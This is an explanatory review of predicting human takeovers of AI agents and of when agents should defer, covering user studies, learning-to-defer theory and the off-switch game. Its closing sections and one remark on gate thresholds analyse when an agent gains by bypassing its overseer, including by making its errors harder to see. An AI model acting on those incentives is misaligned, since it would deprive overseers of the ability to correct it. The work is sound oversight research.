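# Predicting human takeover as a trigger for AI systems to defer

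## Handing over control when a takeover is predicted

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as clicking through web pages, running commands and editing files. Most work under an overseer, a person who watches or is responsible for the agent and can stop it, correct it or act in its place. A takeover happens when the overseer steps in without being asked (many papers call this an "intervention"). Takeover prediction means estimating, before an action runs, how likely the overseer is to step in at that point. The agent can then ask the overseer or hand over control when a takeover looks likely, and otherwise keep working.

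A simpler way to supervise an agent is to have it ask before every action, as the coding agent Claude Code did by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and paid testers in the company's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

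The user can also let the agent run and watch it. However, when Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave a web agent to twelve employees of a large technology firm, eight wanted to leave it running, do something else and check the result later. Their preference is consistent with Herrmann's (2026) argument in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that an AI system should be replaced or reconfigured if users have to monitor it in detail and correct it repeatedly.

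The evidence on whether prediction can do better comes from several fields whose researchers don't always read one another's work. Machine-learning theorists have worked out when a model should abstain or pass a case to a human. Reinforcement-learning researchers have trained models on records of human interventions. Driving researchers have studied for years how control passes between car and driver. More recently, researchers in human-computer interaction and security have recorded people working with web and coding agents. Some of this work is effectively takeover prediction. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly predicted 85.1% of the time whether a user would let an agent have a piece of data, though answering a permission question is not quite the same as stepping in unasked. The review *Adaptive Human-AI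 Collaboration* (2026) concludes that researchers have done better at calibrating whether a system should act, ask or abstain than at working out how it should intervene.

### From proposed action to decision

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing web tasks with an agent. One task was to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. A user might give an agent that task and watch it work through an airline's site.

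The agent reads the page and proposes an action, say a click that sorts the flights by price. The click doesn't run yet. It goes first to the gate, the component that checks each proposed action and decides what becomes of it. Inside the gate is the takeover predictor, a model that estimates the probability that this user would step in at this action. Guo and colleagues write that probability as

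*p*(*y*ₜ = 1 | *o*ₜ, *â*ₜ, *τ*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is 1 if the human intervenes at step *t* and 0 if not. The other symbols are the predictor's inputs: *o*ₜ is the current page (a screenshot plus a structured text version of its elements), *â*ₜ is the action the agent proposes, and *τ*ₜ₋₁ is everything that has happened in the session so far. The history matters a good deal. A click on "Continue" is routine if the user has just confirmed the dates, and much less so if she has already corrected them twice.

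Next the gate compares the estimate with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the predictor gives the sorting click a 1% chance of a takeover. The click runs. Ten steps later the agent has settled on a $640 fare with a seven-hour stop in Dallas and proposes to move on to the passenger details, and now the estimate is 35%. The gate holds the action back. It can return the action to the agent for revision, in which case the agent might look for a shorter connection within the budget, or it can put the matter to the user and let her decide. (How high to set the threshold depends on what a needless interruption costs compared with an unwanted action.)

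Working systems differ in whether they include a revision step. PlowPilot, the browser extension that Guo and colleagues built, has none, and its model outputs only "ask the user" or "continue". Claude Code's auto mode has one, so when its classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. But Anthropic built that classifier to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, not to predict what the user would do.

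### Takeovers, takeover requests and deferrals

In a takeover, the user takes control on her own initiative, for example by grabbing the mouse and picking another flight when she spots the Dallas stop. If the agent reaches the payment page and tells her to type in the card number herself, it is making a takeover request, which is a call for the human to take control. If the agent pauses to ask whether seven hours in Dallas is acceptable, it defers that choice to her but keeps control of the browser. Both the request and the question are deferrals, the general term for a system's decision to hand over a choice or control. A takeover isn't a deferral, because the system didn't decide to hand anything over.

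OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, launched in January 2025, had both kinds of deferral. *Introducing Operator* describes a "takeover mode", in which the agent issued a takeover request, asking the user to enter passwords and payment details. It also describes separate confirmations, which the agent requested before it submitted an order or sent an email.

The same confusion can arise with the driving literature. Much of it concerns cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation outside their design limits, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first conscious input. This measures how quickly drivers respond to a request, not when they would have stepped in without one, which is what a takeover predictor has to estimate.

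### Stepping in, being wrong, doing better

A takeover predictor estimates whether the overseer will step in. People who want a gate often care more about whether the agent is about to make a mistake, or whether the overseer would do better than the agent. Any one of these three things can be true while the other two are false.

A user may take over when the agent has made no error, and get no better result. For example, an agent finds a good flight and clicks "Continue" on a page that takes no payment. The user is nervous because an agent bought her a non-refundable ticket by mistake last month, so she stops this one, searches for ten minutes and ends up with the same flight. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study did sometimes stop the agent pre-emptively, particularly in tasks that earlier errors had forced them to repeat.

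Personal preference is probably a more common cause of takeovers than nervousness, at least in cars. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) had 17 drivers commute with a Porsche speed-control function and record a spoken reason each time they overrode it. Most of the takeovers were not caused by malfunctions. Averaged across drivers, personal preference accounted for 53.7% of them and wrong map or sensor data for 12.3%. Most of the rest happened in traffic situations the function was not designed to handle.

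A user who is reading her email may not take over when the agent enters 14 May instead of 15 May. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often similar errors get through in programming. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect that the visible checks did not catch. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In the other 43 they submitted the faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. So the absence of a takeover is weak evidence that an action was right, and asking the overseer how sure she feels adds little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

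Sometimes the agent makes a mistake and the overseer would do no better. One task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Handing them the problem would have taken up their time without correcting the error.

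The overseer may also have useful knowledge when the agent has made no error. Suppose the agent finds a $380 fare to Miami that meets all of the user's instructions. The user would have chosen Fort Lauderdale, where her sister lives, if the agent had asked about nearby airports. She doesn't think of it while watching the agent search, so she doesn't take over, but a question would still have helped. How often asking would help depends on the person. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though each group had only six or seven people.

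Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, 30 of them wrong. The user catches 12 of the wrong ones, which is 40% and close to the rate for hidden defects in code. She also stops 8 actions that were fine. A perfect takeover predictor flags exactly these 20 actions, so the other 18 errors go through. Catching them would take a more attentive overseer or a separate check for errors, not better takeover prediction.

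A takeover can also be recorded later than the mistake that caused it. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that people correct a system late and then overcorrect. Its algorithm therefore extends each pedal correction backwards along the road, by at most the distance driven in three seconds. A web agent's log has the same problem. If the agent enters the wrong date at step 4 and the user only notices on the summary page at step 9, the log marks step 9 as the takeover, and a predictor trained on the raw log will learn to flag summary pages.

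### Scoring a predictor when takeovers are rare

A handful of measures recur throughout this literature:

- A miss is a takeover that the gate did not foresee.
- A false alarm is a deferral where no takeover would have come, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all non-takeover actions that set off an alert.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are right.
- Recall is the share of takeovers that the predictor catches.
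- AUROC is the chance that the predictor scores a random takeover above a random non-takeover; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 20% predictions come true 20% of the time.

A false alarm occurs when the agent asks the user but the user would not have taken over. Once the agent has asked, no one can observe what the user would have done unasked. In sessions recorded without a gate, false alarms are simple to count because the recording shows whether the user took over.

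In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 takeovers, the base rate is 2%. A predictor that catches 80% of takeovers with a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch 16 and miss 4. It would also raise false alarms on 49 of the other 980 actions. The user would get 65 alerts, of which 16 would be right, a precision of about 25%. For half the alerts to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

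Computer security researchers encountered this problem long ago in systems that scan network traffic for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits such a detector, because attacks are so rare that false alarms from even a small share of innocent traffic far outnumber them. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, adds that people ignore or switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

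Precision depends on the base rate, which differs a lot from one setting to another, so a precision figure means little without it. In Guo and colleagues' test data, which excluded users who never intervened, takeovers made up 14.7% of the steps. The same hypothetical predictor, with the same 80% and 5% rates, would be right in about 73% of its alerts on that data.

Plain accuracy is worse, because a predictor that always answers "continue" can score well. It scores 85.3% on Guo and colleagues' data, and at a base rate of 2% it would score 98%, above the 94.7% of the predictor that catches 16 takeovers out of 20. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but for the same reason it doesn't show the 49 false alarms. If the imaginary predictor gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is 0.875 in both settings. Good calibration doesn't make a predictor useful either. A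 model that answers "2%" for every action is perfectly calibrated at that base rate but can't distinguish a sorting click from a purchase.

The result of 65 alerts with 16 hits has to be judged against the alternative. Compared with a system that asks for approval at every step, the gate spares the user 935 prompts, and the actions it flags are about twelve times as likely as average to lead to a takeover. The 4 misses are harder to judge. They count as takeovers only because the user was watching and would have stepped in. If the gate lets her stop watching, as people want it to, those 4 actions will run without anyone stepping in.

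## Theory: when handing over is the right decision

The oldest theory of deferral includes almost nothing about the human. A model must classify an input, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, but may decline to answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives when it should decline. Later theorists added the person who receives the declined cases, which can change the decision because a model that is often wrong still shouldn't hand over to someone who is wrong more often. Neither theory uses the probability of a takeover, so a gate that predicts takeovers makes the best decisions only under certain conditions.

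### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs *c* whatever the input. The model's best answer to an input *x* is the most probable label. Call the chance that this label is wrong *e*(*x*). If the model answers, it loses *e*(*x*) on average, and if it abstains, it loses *c*. Its choice on one input has no effect on the others, so the total loss is lowest when it takes the cheaper option each time:

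abstain when *e*(*x*) > *c*

If *c* is 0.05, one error is as bad as 20 questions, so the model answers only when it is at least 95% sure. Answering only when confident enough is called selective prediction.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A hypothetical model receives 1,000 inputs. Its chance of error is 1% on 700 of them, 4% on 200 and 20% on the remaining 100.

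| Inputs answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost at *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 35 | 3.5% | 35 |
| All but the riskiest 100 | 90% | 15 | 1.7% | 20 |
| Only the safest 700 | 70% | 7 | 1.0% | 22 |

Answering less always lowers the selective risk here, but past a certain point the questions do more harm than the errors they prevent. Declining the 200 inputs with a 4% risk would prevent 8 errors, but asking those 200 questions would be as bad as making 10.

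Chow also showed that, if a model's probabilities are right, its error rate can be calculated from its reject rate at each threshold, without checking any answers. When the model tightens its threshold slightly, the additional inputs it declines all have an error chance close to that threshold, so multiplying their share by the threshold gives the approximate drop in the error rate. Adding up these drops gives the error rate.

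An overseer may find it hard to put a number on how bad an interruption is. She can instead set a ceiling on selective risk and ask for the highest coverage, or set a floor on coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that in both versions the best strategy is again a threshold on the chance of error, with a random choice for inputs exactly at the threshold. With a ceiling of 1.2% in the example above, the model would answer the 700 safest inputs and a random quarter of the next 200. Both versions work with a score that only ranks inputs by risk, as long as there are labelled examples for setting the threshold. The rule that compares *e*(*x*) with *c* needs the actual probability of error.

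*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For a web agent, that might mean one threshold for purchases and another for ordinary clicks.

### Adding the human

Chow's rule applies the same penalty *c* whether the question goes to a specialist or to someone who is guessing. In 2018, Madras and colleagues included the expert's own errors in the penalty. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes their work as the first learning-to-defer framework. In learning to defer, a model learns to decide, case by case, whether it or an expert should make the decision. The "expert" is whoever receives the case, whether a person or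 another model.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote down the loss of the whole system. A classifier *h* gives an answer, and a rejector *r* outputs 1 to defer and 0 to keep the case (so the rejector does the job of a gate). If *y* is the right answer, *m* is the expert's answer and *c* is the cost of asking, the system loss is the average over all cases of

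1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it isn't. The left half charges the system for the classifier's error when the classifier decides. The right half charges it for the expert's error, plus the asking cost, when the expert decides. With an expert who is never wrong, the formula reduces to Chow's problem.

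The best rule follows from the same argument as before, one input at a time. Defer when

P(expert wrong | *x*) + *c* < P(machine wrong | *x*)

The expert may know things that aren't in the model's input, as a radiologist may know the patient's history. Applying the rule requires only the expert's error rate on cases with input *x*, not the extra information itself.

### A loss that training can use

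A neural network learns through small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss provides no such direction because it counts errors. A small parameter change usually leaves the count unchanged, but occasionally it changes the outcome of a case and the loss jumps.

Clever search doesn't solve this in general. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied the simplest version, in which the classifier and the rejector each split the inputs with a single flat boundary. Even when a pair with zero error exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate meaningfully below 50%, unless NP = RP, an equality that most complexity theorists doubt. Without deferral, the corresponding problem is easy. (This is a worst-case result, and the same paper gives an exact method that works on moderately sized problems.)

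Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smoother loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. The network gives a score to each ordinary label and to "defer", and the usual softmax formula turns the scores into positive outputs *q* that sum to 1. Their surrogate for one training example is

−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer)

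The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification, which falls as the output for the right label rises. The second term applies only when the expert got the example right, and it falls as the output for "defer" rises. When the expert was wrong, the loss therefore trains the network only to predict the label. The two terms compete when the expert was right, because the outputs have to sum to 1. An asking cost *c* reduces the weight of the second term on those examples, to 0.95 if *c* is 0.05.

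Suppose that for some input label A is right 80% of the time, label B is right 20% of the time, and the expert is right 90% of the time. Averaged over many such cases, the three outputs have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 in the loss. The loss is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight, so dividing by the sum of 1.9 gives 0.42 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.47 for "defer". The network defers because "defer" has the largest output. This is the correct decision if asking the expert has no downside, since the expert is right more often than label A.

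This is why the surrogate is consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also minimises the system loss. But this is guaranteed only when the model can represent any function and has unlimited data, and real models meet neither condition.

A more obvious method, which is also consistent, is to train a classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail, using an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose pattern is too complicated for a line. A classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, the larger group can be left to the expert and the classifier can get the smaller group right.

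Joint training also did better in experiments. With 2,000 training images from the standard CIFAR-10 set and a simulated expert, it reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for separate training. In another test, which simulated the human from real people's labels, joint training reached 96.29% and separate training 95.09%. However, the jointly trained system sent about 48% of the images in that test to the simulated human, while the separately trained system sent only about 21%. The experiment didn't penalize these requests. If each one counted as 0.05 of an error, the total per 100 images would be about 6.1 for joint training and 5.9 for separate training, so joint training would lose its advantage, although a system trained with that penalty might ask less often.

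### Stronger guarantees and more experts

The two groups of patients have a perfect solution that the model can represent, and a consistent surrogate can still miss it. Realizable consistency rules this out. A surrogate has this property if, whenever some classifier and rejector in the chosen family make no errors at all, minimising the surrogate within that family finds such a pair. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks it. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proposed one that has it:

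−2 log( *q*(*y*) + 1{*m* = *y*} · *q*(defer) )

The newer surrogate puts the sum inside the logarithm. When the expert is right, the loss is zero whether the network puts all its output on the right label, all of it on "defer", or splits it between the two. The older surrogate becomes infinite if the network puts everything on "defer", so it keeps pushing the classifier to learn cases that the expert will handle anyway.

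On synthetic data where the best possible error was about 7.5%, the new loss had an error of 17.8% and the older surrogate 21.4%. The exact method got 11.2%, which means much of the remaining gap came from the training method rather than a shortage of data. On real data sets, the new loss was about as good as the best competitor. However, the classifier may be poor on the cases it learned to hand over, so an agent using it may lack a good answer when the overseer is absent.

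Mozannar and colleagues couldn't establish whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). They also found losses that have both properties and an H-consistency bound, where H is the family of functions the model can represent. The bound limits how far the system loss can be above the best in H, given how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum. This is useful because training never reaches that minimum exactly.

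All of these methods train the classifier and the rejector together. A developer who adds a gate to an existing agent can't do that, because the agent is already fixed. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) covers this case by counting the fixed model as one of the experts, and its new losses have all three guarantees. The results need further assumptions when there are more than two experts, but a system with one agent and one overseer has only two.

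Adding experts, such as a security team or a stronger model alongside the user, can also cause problems in training, even with a consistent loss. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that if six of eight experts are right on an example, the natural extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives that example seven times its normal weight. Such examples tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the decision hardly matters. Rewarding only the top-scoring correct expert avoids this but lowers the scores of all the other correct experts, including rare specialists. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's accuracy separately from the classifier's probabilities. In their experiments, only their method stayed stable as they added experts.

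The system may also have to choose what to show the expert, as when an agent decides whether to send a user the whole order page or just a question. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) give the best rule, which is to find the option with the lowest penalty for each expert, including the penalty for the information, and then pick the expert whose penalty is lowest. Multiplying one loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of information can lead to the wrong expert. In their example, expert 1 has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 has a penalty of 0.20 either way. Expert 1 without the information is the best choice, but the multiplied loss leads to expert 2 because it counts expert 1's 0.90 penalty, even though the system would never use that option.

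### Three rules, two cases

Chow's rule, learning to defer and takeover prediction can disagree about the same action even when every probability is accurate. This can happen, for example, when the penalty for asking is 0.05 and a gate defers whenever the predicted chance of a takeover is above 0.5.

In the first case, an agent adds up a user's expenses slightly more reliably than the user does, but she distrusts it and often steps in. In the second, an agent has to guess which of two colleagues called Maria should receive a file. The user would almost certainly know, but she is in a meeting and nobody is watching the agent.

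| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 90% | 60% |
| Human right | 85% | 95% |
| Probability of a takeover | 60% | 10% |
| Expected loss if the machine decides | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected loss if it asks | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Selective prediction | Defers | Defers |
| Learning to defer | Proceeds | Defers |
| Takeover prediction | Defers | Proceeds |

Selective prediction defers in case one because a 10% chance of error is above 0.05, and it does not factor in the user's 15%. Takeover prediction gets both cases wrong. Its expected loss over the two cases is 0.60, compared with 0.30 for selective prediction and 0.20 for learning to defer.

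Case one is less clear than it looks in the table. The theory assumes that the machine decides whenever it doesn't defer, but a user who is watching takes over 60% of the time anyway. If her accuracy and the agent's are the same whether or not she steps in, the expected loss from proceeding is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, plus 0.6 times the loss from a takeover when the agent hasn't asked. Asking first is better only if that added loss is above about 0.12 per takeover, a little more than twice the loss from a question. Stopping an agent halfway through a form and working out what it has done could easily be that bad. So there is a reasonable case for asking when a takeover looks likely, even if the user is no more accurate than the agent, but only if takeovers are much more trouble than questions.

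### When takeover prediction gives the best rule

If we again ignore the penalty for unasked takeovers, the benefit of asking is the machine's chance of error, minus the human's chance of error, minus the penalty for asking. The best rule asks whenever this benefit is positive. A takeover gate makes the same decisions only if the takeover probability is above the gate's threshold in exactly the situations where the benefit is positive.

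In case one, the benefit of deferring is −0.10 and the takeover probability is 60%. In case two, the benefit is 0.30 and the probability is 10%. The case with the higher takeover probability has the lower benefit, so no probability threshold gets both right. A threshold below 10% defers in both cases, and one above 60% proceeds in both.

The simplest situation in which a threshold does work is one where the overseer watches every action, takes over exactly when the agent is about to make an error, and is always right when she does. The takeover probability then equals the error probability, and the best rule is Chow's, which is to defer when the takeover probability is above *c*. With an asking cost of 0.05, the threshold should be 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if asking is half as bad as an error. Lowering it to 0.05 would fix case two but not case one.

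These conditions can be relaxed. The overseer may make mistakes, as long as she steps in only when she would do enough better than the agent to justify the trouble. But the predictor has less information than she does, so its probability reflects how often stepping in would help, not how much. A 10% chance that she would stop a non-refundable $1,900 booking can justify asking her, even when a 60% chance that she would change a font doesn't. So the threshold has to vary with the stakes unless they are similar across actions. The agent also must not have learned to lower the takeover probability by means other than acting better, such as making its errors harder to see.

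How realistic this is depends on why the overseer takes over. If she does so out of preference, the right answer is whatever she wants, and she is rarely wrong about that. Preference was the reason for more than half of the takeovers by the drivers Schwager and colleagues studied, so takeover prediction could work well there, at least while the driver is paying attention. Takeover prediction is much less suitable for hidden errors, because the overseer may well miss them, as the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied usually did.

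### Sequences of actions and late feedback

The theory so far treats each case separately, but an agent's actions depend on one another. Suppose an agent takes ten steps with a 1% chance of error at each, and any error spoils the result. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, an agent following Chow's rule never asks, because the chance of error at each step is below 5%. Yet the chance of at least one error across the ten steps is 9.6%. Asking once before the last step would be worth the penalty if the user caught a little more than half of the errors.

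The remedy is to compare total future costs instead of the cost of one step. At each point, the agent estimates the expected cost from now to the end of the task if it acts and if it asks, then chooses the option with the lower cost. This idea predates learning to defer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces it to work by Horvitz in 1999 and by Scerri and colleagues in 2002, who modelled agents that could pass control to a human and take it back, with uncertain response times. The calculation is much harder than Chow's because the agent has to predict how the rest of the task would go under each choice.

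Limited and delayed feedback is a separate problem. Learning to defer usually assumes a training set with the right answer and the expert's answer for every case, but a working system gets much less. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a language model that answers questions or passes them to experts. The model learns whether its answer was right only if it deferred, and only after an expert has reviewed the answer. A mistake can therefore go uncorrected. If a few lucky early reviews make a certain level of confidence look reliable, the system stops deferring at that level and never gets the evidence against it.

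Their algorithm avoids the trap by using, for each confidence level, the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far. It therefore defers a lot at first and less as evidence builds up. Its extra cost, compared with a system that knew the true accuracies from the start, grows at close to the slowest rate that any algorithm can guarantee. But it needs a lot of reviews. One of their experiments ran for 50,000 questions. For a run of that length, with an asking cost of 0.05 and no waiting cost, their formula requires about 258 reviews without a single error at one confidence level before the system stops asking at that level.

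In this model, experts always give the right answer, and the feedback may arrive late but is never wrong. The model doesn't cover mistakes that the reviewer also misses, such as a wrong travel date discovered at the airport.

### When attention is scarce

In the theory above, the expert is always available and every question carries the same penalty. One simple correction, which Mozannar and colleagues include as an option, is to limit the share of cases that go to the expert. But a fixed limit does not adjust for whether she is busy at the time.

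Saketos and colleagues put the questions in a queue. Their best rule defers when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from asking, which includes the delay that one more question causes. Suppose asking a question adds a loss of 0.05, each question still waiting adds another 0.01 per round, the expert answers one question in half of the rounds, and no more questions are coming. The total loss from asking is then 0.06 if the queue is empty and 0.14 if four questions are already waiting. A model with a 10% chance of error on a case should ask in the first situation and answer the same case by itself in the second.

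The expert may also get worse during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) criticises most earlier work for assuming that human reliability is fixed, and describes a system that uses the expert's recent results when deciding whether to defer. It adapted better than earlier methods to changing reliability in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. The same idea might help with approval fatigue, although a gate rarely receives prompt feedback on whether an approval was right.

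Wang and colleagues consider several agents that share one human. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the manager. She is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty in the model.

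An agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. In one example, it asks at once if interrupting the manager is up to 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, and after three failed searches if it is 8 times as bad. An agent that still has other work may do better to ask earlier, because the manager can answer while it works. In another example, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the manager has to answer a question from 50% to 75%, but asking early is still the best policy. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the manager's time.

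The loss from asking a question also depends on who else is waiting. Suppose two agents have no other work and can get their answers only from the manager, who is available half the time. Whichever agent goes second waits two extra periods on average. If one agent loses 4 units per period of delay and the other loses 1, the agent that loses 1 should go second, for an expected loss of 2. A fixed penalty for asking therefore looks doubtful, and a fixed order of priority doesn't work either. In one example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third task.

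Exact solutions become impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of sharing from pairs of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. A policy that ignored the other agents was 1.24% above the lowest cost, so coordination matters little with a few tasks. With 48 tasks, the pairwise method's cost was 12.1% lower than that policy's. They also tested the method with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When searching had a high cost, the method reduced the total cost by 11.2% on average if the human was rarely available, but did not reduce it if the human was always available. The 11.2% figure comes from ten sets of tasks and varied widely between them.

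These agents never act on a guess, and the manager's answers are always right. The model can therefore help decide which question the manager should answer first, but not whether an agent that is 90% sure should act without asking her.

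## Theory: what an agent gains by avoiding intervention

The rules above describe when a designer would want a system to ask. An agent that plans ahead or learns from rewards will ask only if asking serves its own objective, which a takeover may prevent it from reaching. In the simplest model of this conflict, the agent does better by letting the human decide. But it has less reason to do so as it becomes more certain of what the human will decide, and a takeover predictor is meant to increase that certainty.

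### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent whose only goal is to benefit a human, but which is unsure how good its planned action would be for her. The human knows this value, *U*. The agent can act immediately, without consulting her, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the agent off.

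A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Deferring to her therefore brings *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is

E[max(*U*, 0)]

where E is the average over the agent's beliefs about *U*. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. So its average can't be lower than E[*U*], the value of acting, or lower than 0, the value of stopping. If the agent thinks that *U* could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

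Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the human prevents.

This only works because her decision depends on *U*. If she stopped 30% of actions at random, deferring would be worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the agent would do better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning. A calibrated takeover predictor would output 30% in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the probability alone whether takeovers prevent harm or are just a nuisance. If it treats that probability as the chance of a random breakdown, it has a reason to avoid its overseer.

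### When the human makes mistakes

Real overseers are not perfectly rational. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human make the wrong choice with some probability. If that probability is *e* for good and bad actions alike, deferring in the example is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1, the value of acting, as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The agent should therefore defer even to someone only a little better than a coin toss.

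People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more erratic choices. With *β* = 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 4.4. It would be worth 4.1 if she made the same number of errors overall but was equally likely to misjudge either action.

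The tolerance for error is much smaller when the agent is already confident. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an assistant that may book a hotel for a user called Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it's 90% sure she would approve. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her answer. If it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability *m* and does what it thinks she said, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*m*, which is below 40 once *m* exceeds about 1.2%. Neth also questions whether an agent would always value learning her answer. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may avoid information because it could be misleading.

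Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the human in Wängberg and colleagues' model, when she errs, behaves as if she wanted the worst outcome. In their version, she first sends the agent examples of her preferences. Her choices are noisy, so she errs mostly between options of similar value. The agent estimates her utilities from the examples and then acts, does nothing or defers. If she is prone to error and the agent is certain of her utilities, deferring is never its best choice. If the agent is uncertain, deferring may be best, depending on how uncertain it is and how noisy her choices are. When communication carries a penalty, an agent that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

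They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 noisy preferences. Agents that kept only a best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Agents that kept a probability distribution deferred in some runs, and the three methods of calculating the distribution gave similar results. A gate that estimates what the user wants therefore also needs an accurate measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

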